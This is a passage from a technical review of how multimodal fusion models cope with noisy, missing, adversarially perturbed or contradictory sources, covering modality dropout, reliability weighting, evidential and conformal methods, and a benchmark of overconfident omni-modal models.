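| Average | noise on both sources at once | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| Average | worst single source | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| Average | single sources in turn | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Learned mixing | clean data only | 67.7 | 54.0 |
| Learned mixing | noise on both sources at once | 64.8 | 58.3 |
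| Learned mixing | worst single source | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| Learned mixing | single sources in turn | 66.4 | 55.5 |

The ordinary detector lost 31 points when its more vulnerable sensor was noisy. Training against the worst single source recovered 20 of those points. It also reduced the difference between the effects of the two sensors' faults from 22.4 to 3.4 points, which the training objective is designed to do.

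This protection lowered the detector's score on clean data from 72.7 to 67.1 for moderate scenes, and by less than half a point for easy and hard scenes. Kim and Ghosh nevertheless describe the performance on clean data as preserved. The learned mixing layer made the detector more robust even without noisy training, but its score on clean data for moderate scenes was also about 5 points lower.

When both sensors were noisy, the detector with the averaging layer scored lower after training for noise on both sources (47.7) than after training against the worst single source (55.4). This differs from the linear model, in which training for noise on both sources gives the lowest error in that case. Kim and Ghosh suspect that noise on both sources disturbed the learning of features, and that the averaging layer made this worse.

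In another test, they removed data instead of adding noise, keeping 16 of the lidar's 64 beams or one in four lines of the image. With the learned mixing layer, training against the worst single source raised the lower of the two scores from 51.7 to 57.9 but reduced the score on clean data from 67.7 to 66.3.

In both tests, the detectors were trained on the same type of damage they were tested on, so the results may not carry over to other faults. The repeated evaluations used new random noise but reused the same trained detectors, so the published error margins leave out the variation between training runs. The comparison shows that training can limit the loss in performance, but it includes no lidar-only detector, so it doesn't show whether a fused detector with a noisy camera still does better than one without a camera.

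### Faults that the training did not include

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested networks on data damaged in ways that did not occur in training. Domain generalization means performing well in settings that the training data do not cover. One of their datasets consists of 3,381 video clips with sound, in which humans, animals or cartoon characters perform one of seven actions. They trained each network on two of these groups and tested it on the third, after either adding wind noise to the test clips' sound or blurring their video.

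They compared plain joint training with eight specialized methods. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of these nine methods, with their rank among all nine in brackets.

| Method | Clean | Wind noise | Blurred video |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSA (extra self-supervised tasks) | 71.0 (1) | 69.4 (2) | 62.2 (1) |
| SimMMDG (separates shared from source-specific features) | 70.8 (2) | 70.9 (1) | 58.0 (7) |
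| JAT (removes differences between training groups) | 69.8 (4) | 66.8 (5) | 57.6 (8) |
| Plain joint training | 68.9 (6) | 68.2 (4) | 60.1 (5) |
| GMP (adjusts each modality's updates) | 68.7 (8) | 66.7 (6) | 60.8 (3) |

Dong and colleagues conclude that accuracy on clean data does not reliably predict robustness. Their numbers support this much better for blur than for wind. Across the nine methods, the rank correlation between clean and damaged accuracy is about 0.35 for blurred video and 0.77 for wind noise. (The paper's text says that MOOSA rises to first place under damage, but its results table already has MOOSA first on clean data.)

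Some changes in rank are due to chance, because the nine scores on clean data lie within about 3 points and repeated runs of one method typically vary by 1 or 2 points. But SimMMDG was in the top two on clean data in all three runs, so its fall to seventh place is probably real.

The three methods that did best on blurred video all try to balance the modalities during training, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that balancing improves robustness. However, CMRF, another method designed to reduce competition between modalities, came sixth. The benchmark also does not compare these results with those of a video-only network under the same blur, so it is unclear how much the intact sound helped.

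### When a source disappears

A missing source differs from a noisy one because the system can often detect that it is missing. The system can then take all the shared information from the remaining source, which a model with fixed weights cannot do.

**Modality dropout** trains a network to cope with a missing source. It replaces a randomly chosen modality with zeros or another fixed placeholder in some training examples and leaves the others complete. The network must then predict the answer from the remaining modalities. This pushes each encoder to learn the information that the modalities share, even if another encoder learns it faster. The method needs no change to the network at test time, but it cannot restore information that only the missing source contains.

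Dong and colleagues tried modality dropout on the action clips. They also trained separate networks on video or sound alone, though the sound network used a stronger encoder than the fused ones. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Input at test time | Plain joint training | With modality dropout | Separate network for this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and sound | 68.9 | 68.9 | – |
| Video only | 67.1 | 68.2 | 66.8 |
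| Sound only | 28.5 | 32.7 | 28.5 |

Modality dropout did not reduce accuracy on complete input. It raised accuracy by 4 points when video was missing and by 1 point when sound was missing, but only the 4-point gain is larger than the usual variation between runs.

Plain joint training lost 40 points when the video disappeared. The last column suggests that this loss mainly reflects how little the sound reveals about the action, since a network trained only on sound was no more accurate than the joint network without video. Dong and colleagues instead treat such losses as a severe weakness of the fused networks. When the test clips showed humans, removing the sound even improved eight of the nine methods, and raised the accuracy of plain joint training from 75.9 to 78.9 per cent.

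### Worse than a model that never had the source

On these clips, a fused network that lost one modality did about as well as a network trained without it. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, found a less favourable pattern for text and images. They compared three scores:

- a network trained and tested on text and images;
- a network trained and tested on text alone;
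- the network trained on both, tested without the image.

They did this for nine network designs on three yes-or-no tasks: recognizing hateful memes, judging whether an image supports a sentence, and a medical task with X-ray images and text. Some of the designs use cross-attention, in which the features of each modality determine which information the network takes from the other. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

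| Task and fusion method | Text and image | Trained on text alone | Trained on both, image removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and sentence, cross-attention | 86.6 | 81.9 | 66.4 |
| Image and sentence, joined features | 86.2 | 81.8 | 73.0 |
| Memes, cross-attention | 68.8 | 68.4 | 57.6 |
| Memes, joined features | 69.5 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| X-rays, cross-attention | 84.6 | 81.0 | 80.0 |

Comparison with the text-only network separates two causes of the loss. In the first row, removing the image lowers the score by 20.3 points. The text-only network also lacks the image but scores only 4.8 points below the complete network, so missing information accounts for about 4.8 points of the loss. The other 15.5 points come from how joint training shaped the network.

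In all 27 combinations of design and task, the network whose images were removed scored below the text-only network. In five of them, all on memes, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Removing the images lowered the score by 4.7 points on average, whereas a text-only network kept 3.3 of those points.

Sui and colleagues link this avoidable loss to the layers where text and image features interact. The angle between the main input directions of these layers and those in the text-only network had a correlation of 0.91 with the loss from removing the image, after adjustment for differences between types of network. Turning the directions of a single layer back towards those of the text-only network raised the score in the first row by 8.1 points and lowered the score on complete input by only 0.1. This suggests that the changed directions contribute to the loss, which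 the correlation alone does not show.

There is also a simpler explanation for part of the loss. The jointly trained networks had never received an input without an image, so the placeholder itself was unfamiliar. Sui and colleagues tested a remedy that resembles modality dropout: they trained networks on complete inputs and on inputs without the image at the same time. On the task with images and sentences, this had the following effects:

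| Network | Avoidable loss | Recovered by training without images | Cost on complete input | Recovered by editing one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 15.5 | 13.6 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Averaged text and image encoders | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| BLIP-2, a vision-language model | 6.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Training with images withheld recovered more than the paper's proposed editing method did on all three networks. Editing lowered the score on complete input by less and took somewhat less computing time, even counting the time to train the text-only reference network it requires.

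The large effects all come with the caveat that the wording of the task's sentences probably gives away many of the answers. The text-only networks scored about 82, even though it should be hard to judge whether an image supports a sentence without seeing the image. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this concern and report that the pattern also appears on other datasets without such clues.

### Perturbations chosen to cause errors

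Random noise partly cancels out when a model adds up many inputs, but an adversarial perturbation accumulates because the attacker chooses every small change to push the output in the same direction. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01. Independent noise with a standard deviation of ε on every input changes the output by about ε. Changing every input by ε in the most harmful direction changes the output by 100ε.

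Kim and Ghosh extended their linear analysis to such attacks on a two-class classifier. With the coefficients from the earlier example, an attack on source 1 lowers the score of the correct class by (1 + g₁)ε, and an attack on source 2 lowers it by (3 + g₂)ε. The worst-case drop is 5ε with the even split and 4ε with g₁ = 3 and g₂ = 1.

They conclude that if neither source dominates, ordinary training against attacks on both sources at once can protect equally well against an attack on one. In this example, however, an attack on both sources lowers the score by 8ε however the shared weight is split, provided neither weight is negative. Such training therefore allows the best split but does not favor it over other nonnegative splits.

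Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested deep networks with three modalities. A perturbation of any one modality could outweigh the correct information from the two clean ones. Under attack, the three-modality networks did not always do better than a network that used only the attacked modality.

When scores are averaged, one attacked source can outweigh two clean ones. Suppose each source contributes a score, and a positive average gives the correct answer. If two clean sources contribute +1 each and an attack moves the third to −4, the average is −0.67 and the answer is wrong. A majority vote would still be correct, because each source gets only one vote. But a vote ignores how strongly each source supports its answer, which is useful information when no source is noisy, missing or attacked.

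The defence that Yang and colleagues propose tries to identify the attacked source. It adds two parts to an already trained network:

1. An "odd-one-out" network compares the features from all the sources. For three sources it returns four probabilities: one for each source being the inconsistent one, and one for all three being consistent.
2. A new fusion layer combines the features in four ways, leaving out each source in turn and finally using all three. It weights the four results by the four probabilities.

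If the odd-one-out network gives a probability of 0.9 that the camera is inconsistent, the result computed without the camera receives 90 per cent of the weight. The camera still affects the other three results, so the defence only reduces its influence to a tenth.

Yang and colleagues trained these parts on clean examples and on examples where they repeatedly perturbed each source in the way most harmful to the whole network, including the defence. The new parts learned to identify the perturbed source and still give the right answer. The encoders stayed fixed, which saves computing time and helps preserve accuracy on clean data. That accuracy often falls when an entire network is trained on attacks. Keeping the encoders fixed may have a disadvantage, since Kim and Ghosh found that retraining only the fusion part of their detector generally worked less well against noise than training the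 whole network.

Yang and colleagues report these improvements in robustness over earlier methods, without a loss of performance on clean data:

| Task | Sources | Improvement under attack on one source |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing actions in kitchen videos | images, motion, sound | 7.8–25.2% |
| Detecting objects on roads | camera image, lidar depth map, stereo depth map | 19.7–48.2% |
| Judging the sentiment of opinion videos | images, sound, text | 1.6–6.7% |

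The defence looks for inconsistencies between sources, which may explain the differences between the tasks. A camera image and two depth maps of one road scene share the positions and outlines of objects, so a false object in one is easy to notice. A speaker's face, voice and words may express different feelings even without tampering, so an inconsistency is weaker evidence of an attack. The experiments did not test this explanation separately.

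The attacks took the defence into account, which makes the results more convincing. For images, depth maps and sound, the search for a harmful perturbation took only ten steps, so a longer search might find stronger ones. The defence assumes that an attack reaches only one source at a time. This is doubtful for some of these combinations, because a stereo depth map comes from cameras, and the motion input comes from the same video as the images. Interference with the cameras could corrupt two sources consistently, and the lidar would then appear to be the corrupted source.

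### Conditions under which another source helped

Dong and colleagues show that shared information alone was not enough to protect a model. Their networks learned to recognize motor faults from vibration and sound at one motor speed and were tested at another. The table gives the accuracy of three methods in per cent; guessing among the six possible conditions would give about 17.

| Method | Both sources | Without vibration | Without sound | Noise added to the inputs |
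|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCD | 63.3 | 53.1 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| RNA-Net | 56.1 | 16.1 | 67.6 | 23.3 |
| Plain joint training | 45.1 | 20.1 | 46.3 | 16.8 |

MBCD needed sound but not vibration, while RNA-Net was more accurate without sound than with it. The sensors and the task were the same, so the sources contained the same information for both, but the trained networks used it differently. These results come from one pair of speeds, so the exact values may not hold for others.

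The protection was most reliable when training included the fault. Training on noisy sensors, withheld images or attacks improved performance under the same kind of fault in all three studies that tried it. None of the nine methods in the motor test had been trained on the added noise, and all fell to between 17 and 28 per cent. Developers should therefore list the likely faults of each sensor and include them in training, but this does not cover unexpected faults.

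An intact source can also become misleading when the setting changes. In another test, Dong and colleagues trained networks to judge sentiment in English videos and tested them on Chinese ones. Removing the text did not change the accuracy of one method and raised that of the other eight by up to 3.3 percentage points, whereas removing the sound lowered accuracy by up to 30 points. The text might well have been the most useful source if the test videos had also been in English.

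Adding a third source had mixed effects even when no source was faulty. On the action clips with humans, animals and cartoons, adding sound to video and optical flow improved five of the nine methods. On kitchen videos it improved eight, although some of the gains were very small.

Using a better model for the main source can help more than adding another source. In clips of humans, animals and cartoons, CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text from the web, recognized 91.1 per cent of the actions from the images, without training on these clips. The best network that fused video and sound reached 71.0 per cent. But on the kitchen videos, which require finer distinctions, CLIP reached 33.0 per cent and the best fused network reached 64.9 per cent.

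A system that can detect a missing source can switch from the fused network to one trained on the remaining sources. Switching would have given a higher average score in all 27 of Sui and colleagues' comparisons. The approach requires three networks for two sources and seven for three, so it is practical only for a few sources. It also doesn't help when a source still delivers plausible but wrong data, because the system then has to judge from the inputs themselves how far to trust each source.

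## Weighting sources by their reliability, and confidence when they disagree

A fusion system can estimate how reliable each source is in each case and weight the sources accordingly. A camera would then get a higher weight in daylight than in the dark, whereas the inverse-variance weights described earlier are fixed. The benefit depends on how accurate the estimates are.

Suppose a camera gives "car" a probability of 0.99 and a lidar gives "pedestrian" 0.8. If their errors are independent and the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule combines the predictions by multiplying their odds. The camera's odds for a car are 99 to 1 and the lidar's are 1 to 4, so the combined odds are about 25 to 1, a probability of 0.96. But if the camera is overconfident and its 0.99 predictions are right only 70 per cent of the time, its odds should be 7 to 3. Correcting them lowers the combined probability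 of a car to 0.37, which changes the answer to pedestrian.

### Estimating reliability for each case

Many methods estimate a source's reliability from its classifier's class probabilities. A source gets a high weight if one class has nearly all the probability, so an overconfident classifier gets a high weight even when it is wrong. Other methods have the encoder output a mean and a variance for each feature, and treat a large variance as a sign of poor input.

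*Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the variance approach on CREMA-D, the acted emotional speech mentioned earlier, by adding noise to the images. The weight given to the images hardly changed at noise levels below 4 and was still considerable above 10.

Their own method, UDML, which they published in March 2026, learns from noise of known strength:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation σ to one source.
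2. Encode the noisy input as a mean and a variance.
3. Train a small network to predict σ from the variance alone.
4. At test time, square the predicted σ and use it as the source's uncertainty, ρ.

UDML also measures how much the network depends on each source by removing the source and recording how much the class scores change. This gives each source a dependency α, scaled so that the two values add up to 2. A source's weight is proportional to 1/(ρα).

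On CREMA-D, the model's dependency on each source, α, was about 1.6 for sound and 0.4 for images. If both sources are equally noisy, the correction therefore gives sound a weight of 0.2 and images a weight of 0.8. Multiplying each weight by its α gives 0.32 for both, so the two sources have equal influence. Wei and colleagues argue that without the correction, a source that is hard to learn from loses influence twice, once in training and again when its uncertainty is high.

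Equal influence is a good choice only if clean sound and clean images are about equally informative. A high α for sound may come from competition between modalities during training, but it may also mean that voices reveal more about emotion than faces do. The calculation cannot separate these explanations.

The table compares UDML with plain late fusion and with LDDU, an earlier uncertainty-weighted method. It gives accuracy in per cent on CREMA-D and on MVSA-Single, a set of posts with images and text. Wei and colleagues added the noise to half of the test samples.

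| Method | CREMA-D, clean | Noise 5 | Noise 10 | MVSA, clean | Noise 5 | Noise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 58.8 | 49.5 | 47.0 | 76.9 | 63.5 | 55.2 |
| LDDU | 68.6 | 60.3 | 56.1 | 79.7 | 74.1 | 62.3 |
| UDML | 70.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 80.8 | 77.9 | 63.6 |

UDML's advantage over LDDU on CREMA-D grew from 1.5 points on clean data to 7.2 at noise level 5. The advantage was similar for salt noise, which the estimator had not seen in training. However, UDML without its noise estimator reached 64.6 per cent at noise level 5, so more than half of the 7.2 points came from other parts of the method. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because the published tables don't include variation between runs.

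These results measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether the model's confidence fell as the noise increased. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a sample from a rare class may look uncertain because the network has seen few like it. The method may then lower the weight of a clean source.

A source's contribution to a weighted sum also depends on the length of its feature vector. A vector of length 10 with a weight of 0.4 contributes 4 units, while one of length 1 with a weight of 0.6 contributes 0.6. *Dynamic Alignment and Calibration for Multimodal Learning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties weights to confidence less strictly when the vectors differ in length. Its training penalty pulls each source's share of the weight towards its share of the confidence, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 give target weights of 0.6 and 0.4. For vectors of length 10 and 1, the penalty is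 a tenth as strong as for vectors of equal length.

The penalty is also weaker when the two confidences are close, but by at most half. Xu and colleagues define confidence here as the probability of the true class, which is known only during training. At test time, the network must infer the weights from the features, so it may miss a fault unlike any in the training data.

### Dempster's rule and contradictory evidence

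A probability of 0.5 can mean that there is no evidence or that there is strong evidence on both sides. Evidential networks separate the two. For each of K classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k, which is zero or more. With S = K + Σ e_k, the belief in class k and the overall uncertainty are

b_k = e_k/S and u = K/S.

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. With two classes, 18 units of evidence for "car" and none for "pedestrian" give S = 20, a belief of 0.9 in "car" and an uncertainty of 0.1. A source with no evidence at all has an uncertainty of 1.

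Dempster's rule combines two such opinions by multiplying each part of one by each part of the other. Suppose the camera gives 0.9 to "car", the lidar gives 0.9 to "pedestrian", and each keeps 0.1 as uncertainty. The products are:

- 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "car", from the camera's belief and the lidar's uncertainty;
- 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "pedestrian", from the camera's uncertainty and the lidar's belief;
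- 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for uncertainty;
- 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the contradiction "car and pedestrian".

The rule discards the contradiction and divides the rest by 0.19 so that it adds up to 1. This leaves 0.47 for each class and an uncertainty of 0.05, which is half of what each source reported alone, even though the sources directly contradict each other.

The result is the same opinion that 18 units of evidence for each class would give. A low u therefore means there is a lot of evidence, even if it conflicts. The class probabilities are still 0.5 each, so a user who looks at them can see the doubt. The danger of missing this doubt is greater in a system that uses u to decide whether to act.

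Discarding contradictions can also produce a confident answer that neither source strongly supports. If both sources give their remaining 0.1 to "cyclist" instead of keeping it as uncertainty, the only product without a contradiction is 0.01 for "cyclist". Rescaling raises this to 1, which means certainty that the object is a cyclist.

### Discounting beliefs when sources conflict

Dempster's rule assumes independent sources. Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, reject it for drone detection with a colour and a thermal camera, because both cameras observe the same scene. They start instead from averaging, which suits dependent sources:

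b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂) and u = 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂).

In the example, averaging gives 0.45 for each class and an uncertainty of 0.10. The contradiction no longer lowers the uncertainty, but it doesn't raise it either.

Discounted belief fusion, which Bezirganyan and colleagues proposed, adds a step before the averaging. It measures the conflict C by multiplying the first source's belief in each class by the second source's belief in every other class and adding up the products. It then multiplies all beliefs by

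η = (1 − C^λ)^(1/λ)

and moves the remainder to uncertainty. Here C is 0.81, and with λ = 1 the beliefs shrink to 19 per cent of their size. The table shows the results for three situations. "Missing" means that the lidar provides no evidence.

| Rule | Both say "car" | "Car" against "pedestrian" | Camera says "car", lidar missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.99, u = 0.01 | 0.47 each, u = 0.05 | 0.90, u = 0.10 |
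| Averaging | 0.90, u = 0.10 | 0.45 each, u = 0.10 | 0.82, u = 0.18 |
| Discounting, λ = 1 | 0.90, u = 0.10 | 0.09 each, u = 0.83 | 0.82, u = 0.18 |
| Discounting, λ = 2 | 0.90, u = 0.10 | 0.26 each, u = 0.47 | 0.82, u = 0.18 |

Discounting raises the uncertainty only where the sources conflict, but how much it rises depends heavily on λ. Developers need labelled cases of real conflict to choose λ well.

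This method discounts both sources equally, even if only one is faulty. If the developer knows from the conditions that the camera is less reliable, discounting only the camera can settle the conflict. Halving the camera's belief before applying Dempster's rule gives 0.83 for "pedestrian", 0.08 for "car" and an uncertainty of 0.09. The developer must know which source to doubt, and the odd-source defence described earlier tries to learn this.

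### A low calibration error with a weak warning signal

Suttorp and colleagues tested discounted fusion on a benchmark of 318 paired colour and thermal videos, 91 of them for testing. Fusing the two cameras raised the accuracy score to 0.670, from 0.604 for thermal alone and 0.598 for colour alone. Discounting made no measurable difference compared with plain averaging, because the system found almost no conflict.

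Part of the reason is that when one camera detects nothing, the system assigns it an opinion of complete uncertainty rather than belief in "no drone". The conflict C is then zero, so the most common kind of disagreement triggers no discount. The drone is also visible in about 94 per cent of the colour frames and 99 per cent of the thermal ones, so there are few frames in which a camera could wrongly report a drone. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well discounting works when sources actually contradict each other.

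The fused uncertainty had an ECE of 0.057, which Suttorp and colleagues describe as well calibrated. But it was weak at identifying frames where the system had put the drone in the wrong place. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. The fused uncertainty scored 0.626, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

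A detector that gives every frame a confidence of 0.95 and is right in 95 per cent of them has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5, like the constant rain forecast described earlier. A detector can easily come close to this on a benchmark where the drone is nearly always visible.

The fused uncertainty also describes whether a drone is present, while the AUROC here tests whether its location is right. The predicted variance of the box coordinates, which describes the location directly, had a higher AUROC of 0.739. A system that has to warn of misplaced boxes needs uncertainty estimates for both location and class.

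### Should confidence fall when a source is removed?

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, propose that a model's confidence should not rise when a modality is removed. Checking this rule requires no labels. To measure violations, they remove modalities from each test case in random order until one is left, and count how often a removal raises the confidence.

They tested three kinds of model. CPM-Nets works directly with whatever modalities are available, MIWAE first reconstructs the missing ones, and MMTM fuses colour images with depth. MMTM needs both inputs, so they used strong noise instead of removing one. The table gives the range of violation rates across datasets, in per cent.

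| Model | Datasets | Ordinary training | With the regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPM-Nets | 5 | 2.8–44.4 | 2.2–29.0 |
| MIWAE | 5 | 12.5–39.2 | 8.4–30.0 |
| MMTM | 2 | 57.1–58.1 | 47.0–52.6 |

In the plotted MMTM example, removing each modality accounted for about half of the violations, so lowering the weight of one modality in all cases would not solve the problem. Training runs in which MMTM relied more on one modality also had more violations, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.92 on the two datasets.

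The regularizer adds a penalty to the training loss:

max(0, confidence without the modality − confidence with it).

The penalty is zero if confidence falls or stays the same. A version without this limit also rewarded further drops, which made confidence on incomplete inputs extremely low even where the model could still answer correctly.

Violations became less frequent in all twelve comparisons, though some of the changes were within the variation between runs. The regularizer also made some models more accurate under noise. On a set of bird images with text, with strong noise on one source, CPM-Nets had an accuracy of 71.2 per cent after ordinary training and 81.1 per cent with the regularizer, with large standard deviations between runs of 9.1 and 4.4 points. For MMTM, the improvements under noise were below 2 points. In several of the datasets, the "modalities" are different features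 of the same image, not data from separate sensors.

A perfectly calibrated model can break the rule that removing a source should not raise confidence. Suppose two independent sources are each right 90 per cent of the time, and the two classes are equally common. The sources agree in 82 per cent of cases, and their shared answer then has a 0.988 probability of being right. In the other 18 per cent they disagree, and each class has a probability of 0.5. Removing either source then correctly raises the confidence to 0.9, so the model breaks the rule in 18 per cent of cases.

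For an ideal model, the rule holds only on average. Ma and colleagues justify it with mutual information, which is also an average over cases. Applying the rule to every case can be harmful, because training can avoid the penalty by raising the model's confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 when the sources disagree, even though the model has only an even chance of being right. They report that confidence on complete inputs hardly changed overall, but it could still have changed in cases where the sources conflict.

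Following the rule more often does not ensure good calibration either. CPM-Nets classified 96 per cent of a set of face images correctly, but its log loss was 2.198, barely better than the 2.303 from giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, so it was extremely underconfident. The regularizer reduced the violation rate on these images from 39 to 15 per cent but did not change the log loss.

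### Prediction sets when modalities are missing

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. With 99 held-out cases, the usual procedure is:

1. For each held-out case, compute a score: 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true class.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
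3. For a new case, include every class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. Probabilities of 0.55 for "car", 0.35 for "pedestrian" and 0.10 for "cyclist" then give the set {car, pedestrian}. The new case must be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, as with random draws from the same population.

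The guarantee is an average over all cases. If 90 per cent of cases have complete inputs and coverage among them is 94 per cent, an overall target of 90 per cent is met even if coverage is only 54 per cent in the remaining cases, where the camera is missing. If all the held-out cases had complete inputs, the guarantee does not apply to cases without the camera.

*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) proposes a separate conformal threshold for each combination of available modalities. Moayedikia's network produces an evidential output for each modality and fuses them with Dempster's rule, so a missing modality contributes no evidence. He reports that the prediction sets reached their target coverage for every combination on one synthetic and three real benchmarks, without a measurable loss of accuracy.

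The coverage guarantee comes from the separate thresholds, which any trained classifier could use. Moayedikia attributes the guarantee to integrating the method into the architecture, but the architecture can only affect the size of the sets. The theory therefore predicts the advantage in coverage that his method has over a single threshold on the same network. Giving that network separate thresholds too would show whether the special training makes the sets smaller.

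Each combination of modalities also needs its own labelled cases. Two modalities have three possible combinations, three have seven and four have fifteen. A 90 per cent coverage target requires at least nine cases per combination, because with fewer the threshold has to admit every class. With nine cases, the coverage achieved varies from one set of cases to another, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points around the target. With 99 cases, the standard deviation falls to 3 points.

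The assumption of exchangeability is hardest to meet when the cause of one sensor's fault also affects the other sensors. For example, a developer might fill the lidar-only calibration group by deleting the camera images from ordinary drives. If the real camera fails mostly in heavy rain, which also disturbs the lidar, the real lidar-only cases are harder than the ones used to set the threshold, and coverage can fall below the target.

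The groups also depend only on which sources are present. A frozen, noisy or manipulated camera image counts as present, so the input gets the threshold for complete inputs. The guarantee therefore covers missing sources but not sources that contradict each other.

### Abstention when video, sound and text conflict

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) studies contradictions in general-purpose models with a test built from 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or a guitar. People recognized the subjects about equally well from video, sound or text alone, in 93 to 95 per cent of cases. The questions require recognizing the subject and knowing a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. Each question has four answers and an option to abstain.

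Each of the 255 questions appears in eight conditions. One leaves everything in place, and the other seven replace one or more of the video, sound and text with material about other subjects. There is one set with real recordings and one with AI-generated recordings, for a total of 4,080 instances. Al Nazi and colleagues tested ten models in March 2026. The table gives their average accuracy on the generated recordings when they answered without writing out their reasoning.

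| Sources left intact | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Video, sound and text | 90.0 |
| Video and text | 89.3 |
| Sound and text | 83.9 |
| Video and sound | 70.5 |
| Text only | 79.6 |
| Video only | 68.7 |
| Sound only | 36.4 |
| None (abstaining is nearly always correct) | 52.6 |

Replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, compared with 6.1 for the video and 0.7 for the sound. The models also did better with intact text alone than with intact video and sound together. Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on text. However, models may recognize sounds less well than people do, in which case giving sound little weight would be sensible. The benchmark's creators also acknowledge that the text passages may be richer than the recordings.

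The claim that sound actively harms most models is weaker, because the evidence for it partly reflects the scoring. Abstaining counts as wrong when only the sound is intact and as right when everything is replaced. Gemini 2.0 was right in 10.2 per cent of cases in the first condition and 81.8 per cent in the second, but a model that ignored the sound and abstained in both would show the same pattern.

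The next table shows how often selected models abstained and how much their average confidence exceeded their accuracy. Confidence here is the probability of the chosen option, which may be the option to abstain. The confidence values for Gemini 2.5 were calculated slightly differently, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Abstained, none replaced (%) | Two replaced | All replaced | Excess confidence, none replaced (points) | All replaced |
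|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0 | 1 | 98 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | 8 | 44 | 81 | not available | not available |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning version | 2 | 23 | 61 | 5 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1 | 20 | 60 | 3 | 37 |
| Phi-4 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 6 | 53 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 57 |

All ten models abstained too rarely when all three sources were replaced. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5 per cent with intact sources to 60 per cent in that condition, but its average confidence fell only 3 points, to 97 per cent. Across the eight models with usable data, confidence exceeded accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the sources agreed and by 15 to 57 points when all were replaced, so good calibration on consistent inputs did not carry over to contradictory ones. Chance does not explain the increase in overconfidence, because with 255 questions per condition the standard error of the accuracy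 is at most about 3 points.

It is less certain that models abstain too often when two of the three sources are replaced. The three sources then point to different subjects, and a cautious person might decline to answer. The human labels nearly always require an answer, probably because the intact source is usually the only one that supports any of the options. The list of options therefore shows which source to trust. Without the options, the accuracy of two Qwen3-Omni models fell from about 66 to 6 per cent in this condition, but only from about 90 to 66 per cent when nothing was replaced.

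Asking the models to reason in writing before answering raised average accuracy from 61.6 to 65.7 per cent with two sources replaced, but lowered it from 52.6 to 45.8 per cent with all three replaced, so the models abstained less often when they should have abstained. For six of the eight models with data, confidence was close to 100 per cent in nearly every condition. Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that reasoning increases overconfidence. On the generated recordings, however, the ECE rose for the five models where they computed confidence over the five options and fell for the three where they used the probability of the answer token. As explained earlier, token probabilities can be high after written reasoning even when repeated samples disagree.

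All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. The September 2026 audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* also found overconfidence in newer models, but it measured the confidence percentages those models stated, not how often they abstain when video, sound and text conflict.
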